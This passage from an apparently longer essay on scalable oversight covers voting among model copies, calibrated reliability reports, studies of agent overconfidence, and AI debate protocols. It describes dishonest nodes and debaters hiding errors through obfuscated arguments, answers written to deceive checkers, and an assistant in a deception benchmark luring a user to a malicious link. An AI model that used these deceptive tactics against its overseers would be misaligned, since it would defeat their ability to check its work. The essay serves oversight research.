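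Several copies answer each step, and the system accepts the first answer to get k votes more than any other. If a copy is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ].

The probability that a run of s steps succeeds is the probability of getting one step right, raised to the power s. Suppose a copy errs once in 1,000 steps, roughly the rate that the researchers measured for responses of normal length. Taking the first answer each time would give almost no chance of finishing a million steps correctly. A majority vote among three answers would succeed about 4% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes about 35%, and requiring a lead of three about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

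Giving each agent a single move limits the computation needed. If each agent had to make m moves, its copies would have to get all m right before they could agree on the sequence, and the expected computation would include a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹. For an agent that gets each move right 99% of the time, this factor is about 2.7 at 100 moves and about 23,000 at 1,000 moves. With one move per agent, the expected computation grows in proportion to s × ln s.

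Before counting votes, MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again. Responses beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had become confused and started reasoning in circles. Long responses were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The larger benefit was a drop in shared errors, where several copies get the same step wrong. If copies failed independently, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. The researchers saw many more such steps when they allowed long responses and repaired bad formatting, and fewer when they discarded both kinds of response.

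They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because they estimated that it would be the cheapest proprietary model for this task, saving thousands of dollars over the others. The required lead was three votes, so the run needed at least 3.1 million responses, and most of the cost came from these first three votes per step. The run finished with every move correct.

Step 10,241 came closest to failing. It took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other step. In the two wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. Both answers gave the same illegal move but recorded the new position differently, so the system counted them as separate candidates. The correct answer eventually won the vote. A few steps like this, where most copies make the same mistake, would be enough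 to ruin a run even if its average error rate were excellent.

### What the puzzle left out

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether agents could carry out instructions, and supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. Cognizant summarized the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". No agent had to decide whether moving disks one at a time was a sensible approach.

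Each step also had one correct answer in a fixed format, which a short program could check. The vote didn't use such a program, but the known answers let the researchers measure the error rate beforehand, choose the model and the number of votes, and confirm the final result. The node that compares four cities for a buyer has no fixed answer format and no known answer to check against. Two good reports on the same city may not share a sentence, and nobody can measure the error rate in advance without already knowing which city is best.

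Work on the puzzle was also unusually easy to hand over, because a list of disks fully describes the puzzle's current state. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates the effect of less complete handovers. If each one loses something essential with a small probability h, the chance of success over L steps is at most about e^(−(L − 1)h), however good the voting is. With a million steps and one such loss in 100,000 handovers, the limit is about 4.5 in 100,000. For a task that long, both the voting error and the handover loss have to be around one in a million or less. Summaries of a neighbourhood can't be nearly that reliable, although most trees would have far fewer steps.

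In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let agents choose the splits as well. Some agents proposed how to break a multiplication into two simpler problems and how to combine the results, and other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. This experiment is closer to recursive oversight, but it is still arithmetic, where good ways to split a problem are well known and anyone can check the product.

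### When there are many good answers

Agents can judge one another's answers instead of having to produce matching ones. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026), one model writes an answer and several checkers vote to approve or reject it. If too few approve, the model writes a new answer and the checkers vote again. This could help with Christiano's example of 99 good answers and one bad one, because the checkers only need to recognise a good answer.

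In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. It gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. When four of six checkers had to approve an answer, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. In another test, where a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password secret from an attacker, the failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%.

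Watts and Sokol prove that more checking can push the failure rate as low as anyone likes, provided that checkers approve some good answer more often than any bad one. Their calculations suggest that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would take only 109 to 160 times the resources of a single unchecked answer. These figures extrapolate from 50 or 100 sampled answers, which are too few to reveal a rare bad answer that checkers approve more often than any good one. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can entirely rule out such an answer when the number of possible answers is very large. The most obvious example would be an answer written to deceive the checkers.

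### Nodes that abstain

A node that isn't sure can decline to answer. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) analyse networks in which every node either abstains or certifies an answer, and certified answers are always correct. They borrow the method from codes that recover data lost in transmission. The danger is that such a network gets stuck with some questions unanswered.

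The paper's example is a four-step proof with an arithmetic slip in step 3. A separate agent examines each step, and three further checks test groups of steps: 1, 2 and 3; 2, 3 and 4; and 1 and 4. A check passes if every step in its group is valid and fails otherwise. Suppose the agents certify steps 1 and 2 but abstain on 3 and 4, and the check on steps 2, 3 and 4 runs out of time. The check on steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 must be valid. The check on steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since 1 and 2 are valid, the fault must be in step 3. All four steps can therefore be judged even though three of the seven participants gave no answer.

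Small changes can prevent the faulty step from being identified. If the check on steps 1, 2 and 3 also times out, nothing locates the error. If the check works but the agent for step 2 abstains too, a negative result shows only that step 2 or step 3 is wrong. The check may also find the fault but send its result in a form that the next agent can't use. Each problem needs a different repair, and adding more agents to examine the steps won't fix a broken check or an unusable result.

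Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call a group of unanswered questions a *certificate-stopping set* if no check can settle any of them using only what is known outside the group. They prove that a network answers every question if and only if its unanswered questions contain no such set. Otherwise, the network ends with the largest such set still unanswered, and further rounds of messages don't change that.

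The computer network from earlier can get stuck in this way. Suppose neither the server node nor the router node can certify its part, and a test of both together fails. At least one part is faulty, but neither node can determine more without information about the other. Testing the router alone might help. If it passes, the server must be at fault, but if it fails, the server could still be either sound or faulty, because one fault is enough to explain the failed joint test. A successful joint test would have cleared both parts, which is why passing checks are often more informative than failing ones in this model.

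Extra checks remove every stuck group up to a given size if, for each of these groups, at least one new check can settle one of its members. The designer can pick the checks at random. Suppose there are 100 possible stuck groups, a random check has a 20% chance of helping any given group, and one check in ten fails to report. By the paper's formula, 52 random checks are enough to bring the chance that any group stays stuck below 1%. If helpful checks are much rarer, as they may be in a large network with only a few awkward dependencies, correspondingly more checks are needed.

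All of this depends on certificates being correct. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik exclude confident wrong answers and correlated failures from their model, and note that a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. In the house tree, a price node that has found only two recent sales fits the model if it abstains, but not if it guesses and certifies the guess. Voting might catch a wrong guess, but not if every copy bases its guess on the same two sales.

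## How a node tells others how far to trust its answer

The price node can reduce this danger by telling its parent about the two sales. A *reliability report* is what a node tells its parent about how far to trust its answer, and why. A useful one from the price node might contain:

- the answer: a two-bedroom flat here costs about £310,000
- a probability: 70% that the buyer can find one for under £320,000
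- the evidence: two sales this spring
- what the node left unchecked: whether either flat needed repairs
- the source: the council's property register

The probability should be *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which the node gives a probability of 70% turn out to be right. The parent can use the evidence to challenge the probability. For example, a neighbourhood node that knows how much flats in the area vary in size might think that two sales can't justify 70%. The parent can also use the unchecked item to decide what to ask next.

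The node names its source because another branch may have used the same one. It can't see the other branches, so the most it can do is describe its sources precisely enough for the parent to compare them. The parent can still miss a shared source, since two property websites may both copy their prices from the same register without citing it.

Reports like these take up space. A person with 15 minutes can easily read six of them, but a node limited to ten words couldn't read even one. In meta-execution, a node could put the evidence and sources behind a pointer, which its parent would open only when the answer was both important and doubtful.

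### Five claims at 90%

Suppose a neighbourhood suits the buyer only if it is affordable, safe, quiet, close to work and near a good school. Five nodes each confirm one of these claims with 90% confidence, and their figures are perfectly calibrated. The neighbourhood node still can't work out how likely all five are to be true.

If the nodes used unrelated sources and their errors are independent, the chance that all five claims are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But if all five nodes relied on the same brochure, and the only risk is that it describes a different neighbourhood with the same name, the claims are either all true or all false, and the chance is 90%.

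In the worst case, five claims that each have a 10% chance of being false give a 50% chance that one of them is false. Suppose the nodes took their facts from a table with ten entries, and someone mistyped exactly one. If each claim depends on a different entry, each has a 10% chance of being false, and since no two can be false together, the chances add up to 50%.

In general, the chance that all the claims are true is at most the probability of the least likely one. By the bound on a tree's essential nodes, it is at least 1 minus the sum of the claims' chances of being wrong, or zero if this is negative. With ten claims at 90% each, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 90%, and it would be 35% if the claims were independent. A parent given only the probabilities cannot narrow this range.

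Knowing the claims' sources improves the estimate. If three of the five claims rest on the brochure and the other two on separate records, the chance that all five are true is 0.9³, or about 73%. The shared source makes the conclusion more likely here, but in a vote among copies it would make their agreement less informative.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Nodes also need a reason to report their confidence honestly, and a scoring rule can provide one. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. If a node gives its answer a probability p, its score is

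(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A node that reports 70% scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

Suppose the node privately believes that its answer has a probability q of being right. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The node's choice of p affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so the node does best by reporting honestly. If q is 0.7, the node expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The second term shrinks as q gets closer to 0 or 1, so a node can also improve its expected score by finding out more.

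Some penalties encourage a node to exaggerate its confidence. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, the same node's expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

Blame can push nodes in the other direction. Suppose a parent dislikes failures so much that a wrong answer's Brier score counts five times. A node then does best by reporting

q / [q + 5(1 − q)].

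If five nodes are each 90% sure but report 64% because they fear blame, a parent who takes their figures at face value and assumes independence will calculate an 11% chance that all five are right, instead of 59%. The parent could correct for this if all nodes feared blame equally, but some will hedge more than others. A node can also protect itself by listing so many unchecked details that the parent can't tell which ones matter.

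Researchers have started to train agents with rewards for honest confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that compares an agent's stated confidence with whether it eventually completes the task. In a text-based simulation of household chores, the agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without lowering its success rate. But it did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A parent could use such an agent's confidence to decide which questions need more help, but not to choose among several answers to the same question. The main results come from models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

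Scoring also requires someone to find out whether the answer was right. The next sale will test the price node's estimate, but we may never learn whether the buyer chose the best city.

### Doubts that disappear on the way up

An honest report is useful to the buyer only if the nodes in between pass on the doubts it contains. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient can do little to check the conclusion and has to rely on trust in the sender.

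In the house tree, this could happen in two steps. The price node reports a 70% chance that the buyer can afford a flat, based on two sales. The neighbourhood node writes that the area is affordable and quiet, with a good school. The city node then recommends the area as the best of its five. No node has lied or made a mistake about the facts, but the buyer books a visit without knowing that the price was in doubt.

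A tree can't avoid this by sending everything upwards, because the buyer would then have to read all 120 feature reports. Each node has to be selective, and it makes sense to pass on the doubts that could change its parent's decision. The city node should mention the two sales if the second-best neighbourhood is almost as good and clearly affordable, but the doubt matters less if every other neighbourhood is far worse. The neighbourhood node sees only its own area and can't tell which case applies, so it may need to pass on doubts that turn out not to matter.

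### Would shared goals be enough?

People in a company may hide doubts to protect their careers. John Wentworth thinks the nodes in HCH would have much the same trouble communicating, even though they are copies of one person with the same goals. In the bureaucracies he had worked in or around, most people meant well, and a great deal of information reached the top. Government intelligence services exist to support a few decision-makers, much as HCH supports the person at the top, and he considered them no less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies.

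Wentworth attributes this to a scarcity of good interfaces, by which he means ways of dividing a problem neatly between people. He thinks new ones are hard to discover. Part of the difficulty is that judging specialist work takes some specialist knowledge. A buyer who can't tell a real expert on schools from an impressive fraud probably can't tell who would be able to, so a buyer who asks another node to assess the expert faces the same problem in choosing that node. A reliability report doesn't solve this either, because the buyer still has to decide whether to believe it.

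Wei Dai objected that people in existing institutions have an incentive to distort who gets credit for results. He argued that economic theories of why firms and markets work badly all assume that people want different things, and that dropping this assumption would remove most of the inefficiency from the theories. We might therefore not learn much about HCH from human institutions.

Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who were basically on the same side. He also expected the people in HCH to keep some human reflexes, such as concealing evidence against their own answers. He thought assigning credit matters at least as much for the information it provides as for the incentives.

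Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends, until they replaced the rules with a charge. Each person could do as they liked, but had to calculate the risk of infection they had taken and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance. The residents already trusted one another to be honest, but the charge still greatly reduced the negotiating, because it turned a complicated question about how one person's choices affected the others into a number. A calibrated probability could do something similar in a delegation tree, if everyone calculates it the same way.

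Dai answered that detailed, time-consuming work isn't necessarily a serious problem for a tree with unlimited labour. Joe Collman similarly thought Wentworth had mostly shown that HCH would be inefficient, not incapable, since it could spend more than 99% of its time on robustness. The person at the top could pass a difficult question unaltered to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise one another's work. Nodes could ask about possible misunderstandings at every step. Collman wasn't sure that HCH could solve every kind of problem, but he saw no strong reason to expect a wrong answer from it rather than an admission of its limits. He was less confident about iterated amplification, which doesn't have the resources for such elaborate arrangements.

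Wentworth doubted that people would know how to make all this extra effort useful. If a tree's work leaves out an important question, someone watching won't notice unless they already know that the question matters.

Collman's reply is a good reason not to treat the failures of bureaucracies as proof that HCH must fail. But he assumed a capable, cautious and well-calibrated person. The trees people can build today consist largely of language models, whose calibration researchers have measured.

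### How well models judge their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 software tasks, then asked another copy of the same model how likely the finished work was to be correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the work was correct. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These errors compound when a parent combines several answers. If GPT-5.2-Codex did five independent parts of a job at these rates, the parent would calculate a 21% chance that all five were right, when the real chance is about 0.5%.

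The copies also had trouble telling good work from bad. AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 50%. The copies scored between 51% and 58%, and between 53% and 64% when they saw only the task, before any work had begun. The differences were not statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking program reassured the copies.

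Asking reviewers to look for bugs helped. In one case, a one-line change added a field to a list. An ordinary reviewer thought it was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that a later step would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%. The change failed. The second report was also more useful to a parent, who could check the step it named.

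For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, looking for bugs lowered confidence about equally on good and bad work. It reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 percentage points to 30. A simple statistical correction reduced the gap to 1 point. Such a correction has to be fitted to known results on similar tasks, and although it makes stated confidence right on average, it can't show which answers are wrong.

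Agents that search for information seem to judge themselves better, but only once they have finished. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models answer hard questions using web searches and asked for their confidence at every step. Average confidence was 77% halfway through, but only 31% of the runs eventually succeeded. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still much too high. But AUROC had reached 85%, whereas none of the uncertainty measures tested had exceeded 60% at the halfway point.

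Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes of direction. On one set of questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and an average of 8.5 times per run. An agent's early confidence therefore applies to a line of search it may soon abandon. Restarting the task when the final confidence was low worked better than interrupting the agent as soon as it expressed doubt. A parent who wants a reliability report should therefore usually wait for the finished answer. Halfway reports were more informative on command-line tasks (AUROC between 66% and 78%), where early actions have lasting effects.

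The gap between 85% and 58% may come partly from what the agents could check. Li and colleagues' agents could look for more evidence before giving their final confidence, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read the program but couldn't see its test results.

Other measurements also show overconfidence. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked through software tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. The paper recommends using stated confidence to rank answers, and treating it as a probability only after recalibration. Newer models may do better, but a parent node would need a record of their results to know.

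### Sending doubtful parts to people

If confidence can at least rank answers, a tree could keep its confident answers and send the other parts to a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The model split each question into parts, answered them and gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. Parts with a confidence below 0.8 went to people, who could also change the other answers. The model then combined the answers into a final one.

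In the study, 420 participants answered questions without help and 59 used this method. The researchers tried the method only on the 191 questions where the model was least confident, and kept 122 of these for the final test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the majority answer where several people saw the same question. The last column also includes questions from pilot rounds.

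| Question set | Test questions | People alone | Model alone | With delegation | Parts sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (finding facts) | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 55.0 | 48.6% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0.5% |
| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning) | 46 | 28.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 21.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 32.6% |
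| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 57.1 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 4.0% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 2.3% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 12.5% |
| All | 122 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 29.5 | 20.0% |

Overall, delegation did worse than either people or the model alone. But without the 17 questions about deception, it got 36 of the remaining 105 right, compared with 34 for people and 32 for the model. With so few questions, that difference could easily be chance.

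Delegation looked most promising on FACTS Search, where a question might require several separate facts. The model was often unsure of a particular fact, and a person could look it up. On QuALITY, only about one part in 200 reached a person. Delegation beat unaided people by 25 points, but its score was the same as the model's own, so the gain is almost no evidence about the value of human help.

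On GPQA Diamond, the model sometimes gave every part a confidence of at least 0.9, sent nothing to a person and still got the final answer wrong. The fall from 50% to 8.3% may exaggerate the harm, because the correct answer was always the first option, which people chose unusually often on these questions.

A minimum confidence for each part also doesn't guarantee much about the whole answer. The model split questions into about nine parts on average. If nine independent parts must all be right and each has a confidence of exactly 0.8, none goes to a person, but the chance that all nine are right is only about 13%.

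The deception questions, which were about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, failed for a different reason. In one conversation, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this conversation into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away, and none about the assistant's behaviour. High confidence in the answers was therefore irrelevant to the original question, which a useful report would have listed as unchecked.

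Sending whole questions to people hardly helped either. In a larger test of 952 questions, the model scored 68.9%, and the best combination of model and people scored 69.3%. People were right and the model was wrong on 85 questions, but the system sent only nine of these to people. On the other 76, the model's average confidence was 0.70 even after recalibration. On the deception questions, none of the 39 confidence measures tested separated right answers from wrong ones appreciably better than chance.

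Another 46 participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, before giving their own. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and they adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

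## How to check untrusted answers by opening only a few branches

A dishonest node can write a convincing reliability report. For example, a city node trained to sell flats in one neighbourhood could recommend it with 95% confidence, cite the council's register and leave out the burglaries. The buyer could catch this by reading the 35 reports underneath, but delegation was meant to save that work. Debate rewards a second model for finding the lie, so the buyer only has to open the branch the two models disagree about.

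### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One debater gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims that support it. An opponent picks one to contest. The first debater then breaks that claim down, and this continues until the disagreement is small enough for a person to judge. Whoever is right about the last claim wins the debate. Papers on the theory often call the debaters Alice and Bob, and either could be a person or a model.

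*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. Alice submits a large change to a program, and Bob objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob contests the step that calls a library, Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can check which version is in use without understanding the rest of the change.

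Even a very long calculation can be checked in few rounds. Suppose Alice claims that a calculation of about a million steps ends in "yes". She states what the calculation looked like halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks that half. Alice then states what the calculation looked like at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check. But Bob has to know each time which half is wrong. The original theory assumed he would, because it gave both debaters unlimited computing power.

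### Errors that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and judges, many about physics problems. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics, such as using a vague word early on and later choosing whichever meaning was most convenient. Their remedy for this with models is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question the copy, which has no access to the rest of the debate.

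They had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know there is an error but neither can feasibly locate it. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests show that the number can be factored, but they don't reveal the factors. Alice claims it has none, and supports this with two sub-claims: there is no prime factor below some number X, and there is none above it. At least one sub-claim is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know reliably which one to contest.

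Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that checking his proof is much easier than factoring. But as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these looked much more like honest arguments. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a related sub-claim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then asserts that it is true and that it implies the answer. If the sub-claim is false, the debater now has a false assumption to argue from. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

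In formal logic, the effect is exact. Let F be a false statement, and A a statement that nobody can confirm or refute. Alice claims A, and also claims "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one is false, but Bob can't tell which. Alice can split both claims in a similar way, using new unknown statements, so that exactly one of four claims is false. There are 1,024 claims at the bottom after ten rounds and more than a million after 20, but still only one is false.

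If Bob contests branches at random, he has about one chance in a million of finding the error after 20 rounds. He can honestly say only that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. If the judge ignores this objection, Alice can defend false answers, and if the judge accepts it, Bob can defeat true ones.

Honest arguments about the physics questions were long too. The researchers drew partial trees for two of them, and one had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a claim at the bottom, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. Nobody on the project had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the dishonest arguments, so it isn't clear how well those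 errors were hidden.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. A node may choose a decomposition that includes questions its assistants can't answer, and its parent can't always tell this from a good decomposition without opening the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw were the argument wrong. The argument must therefore be small, or so robust that it takes many errors to make it wrong.

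### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the search by removing the recursion. Alice writes out every step of her argument, so she can't hide an error behind a claim she hasn't expanded. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is *doubly efficient* because the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, while the judge needs far less. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

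People often disagree about a step, so the paper also covers uncertain judgements. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if the fraction who see such a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

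This works if small errors in these estimates can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Suppose we replace the raters with others whose chance of saying "yes" differs by at most δ on every question. The plan has sensitivity K if this changes the chance of a final "yes" by at most about Kδ. If K is 2, a shift of one percentage point in every judgement changes the chance of a final "yes" by at most about two points. The number of ratings needed for the disputed step grows with K². With the paper's constants, millions of ratings are needed even when K is 1, so the theorem is a guide to how the number of ratings grows, not an estimate of how many a real debate would need.

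The main drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. In the programming example, Alice would have to explain in advance how and why every part of the code works. A tree with a million nodes at the bottom would need only a few human judgements, but the models would still have to produce the whole tree. The guarantee also covers only arguments that a person could have checked in full, given enough time, and it assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

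### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate brings back the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the error:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the question into sub-claims. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
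4. They split that sub-claim and continue until a person judges the last one.

Alice now has to show where Bob's probabilities are wrong. In the last round, her score is

S × (y − p),

where p is Bob's probability and y is 1 if the person accepts the sub-claim and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if Alice said that the probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob's score is the negative of hers. In earlier rounds, Alice can score if Bob's probability for a claim doesn't match what his probabilities for its parts imply.

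Suppose Alice's answer depends on ten sub-claims and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the answer is certainly wrong and still give each sub-claim a probability of 90%, as in the earlier example of the mistyped table. If Alice picks a sub-claim at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. Her expected score is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

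So hiding the error from both sides earns her nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can do this on average over many questions, using not much more computation than she does. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly adjusting his probabilities until Alice can't tell them from the truth. Nobody can run this construction, because each adjustment requires the true answers, so researchers would have to find a suitable Bob by training. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the guarantee is practical only when each split has few sub-claims.

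### Stable decompositions

A dishonest Bob could use the same probabilities against a true answer. Suppose Alice splits her answer into ten necessary claims, splits one of those into ten, then splits one of the new claims into ten again, and every claim is true. Bob can deny the answer completely while being wrong by only 0.1 about each claim after one split, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three.

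To discourage this, the protocol makes later rounds count for more. If the stakes rise fourfold each round, an error in the last round counts 256 times as much as one in Bob's first estimate. But 256 × 0.001 is only about 0.26, while Bob gains 1 by denying the answer, so he still benefits from lying. Honest Alice can be sure of winning only if a large lie about the whole requires a fairly large lie about at least one of its parts.

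A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. If an answer depends on ten claims all being true, ρ is 10. If a claim counts as true when most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do, at least 17 of those 66 sub-answers must be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With three such splits, Bob would have to be wrong by at least about 1/64 in the last round. Since 256/64 is 4, he would lose more than he gained by lying.

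An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this by limiting changes in the marginal probability that a sub-answer is wrong (the chance that it is wrong overall), instead of changes in the conditional probability (the chance that it is wrong given what we know about other sub-answers).

This makes a large difference for the 66 papers. Suppose each has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, even given which of the earlier ones are wrong. Then the chance that 17 or more are wrong is at most about 0.02%. But if 10% is only each paper's overall chance, the errors may occur together. A liar could leave every paper correct 61% of the time and make 17 randomly chosen papers wrong the other 39%. Each paper would still be wrong only 10% of the time, but the majority would be wrong in 39% of cases. Under the corrected definition,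 a decomposition has to withstand this kind of coordination.

Stability only protects correct answers from being rejected. If Alice's decomposition is unstable, an honest Bob can still win on average, so the protocol sometimes rejects a correct answer but doesn't reward Alice for a hidden error.

### A debate about 99 papers

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, handles the same problems without asking Bob for probabilities. Alice, defending a social science paper, says that 66 of the 99 published papers in the field support one of its claims. If a majority doesn't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. Bob contests one of the 66 at random, which gives him at least a 17/66 chance, just over a quarter, of picking a false example. If he could repeat this 17 times, the chance of finding no false examples would be less than 1%.

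Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single false example would overturn the majority, and a random check would find it only 2% of the time. Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain. The protocol instead lets him show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. If he does, Alice loses immediately, even if all 50 papers support the claim.

To apply this to other aggregation rules, the paper uses *fractional block sensitivity*. Call a set of sub-answers a sensitive block if changing all of them would change the combined answer. With 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Give each sub-answer i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible total:

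ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q).

The best choice is a weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 supporting papers and zero for the other 33, which gives ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. This is the same number as in the definition of stability, because the two conditions are equivalent. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

Bob can also use the weights to choose which sub-answer to contest, picking sub-answer i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's combined answer is wrong, the sub-answers she lied about form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-answers, but not which of them are false.

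Bob may need to check some parts more often than others. If the claim also requires one particular dataset to be genuine, that dataset gets a weight of 1 and ρ rises to about 4.9. Bob then contests the dataset about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1.2% of the time.

Bob and Alice repeat the procedure at each level. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a limit for ρ. Alice loses if her sub-answers don't lead to the answer she is defending, or if ρ is above the limit. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-answer, Alice splits that one, and they continue until a person judges the last claim. If the tree has d levels of splitting and Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least

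1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of catching a false answer in one debate is at least 1/64. Running the debate 293 times, with new random choices each time, raises that chance to at least 99%, and a person has to judge only 293 claims. Opening the whole tree would mean checking 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom.

The saving depends heavily on how much agreement Alice can claim. In the table, the number of lies is the fewest that could make her answer wrong, and ρ³ applies to a tree with three such levels.

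| Supporting papers, out of 99 | Rule | Lies needed | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Majority | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 | Majority | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 55 | Majority | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
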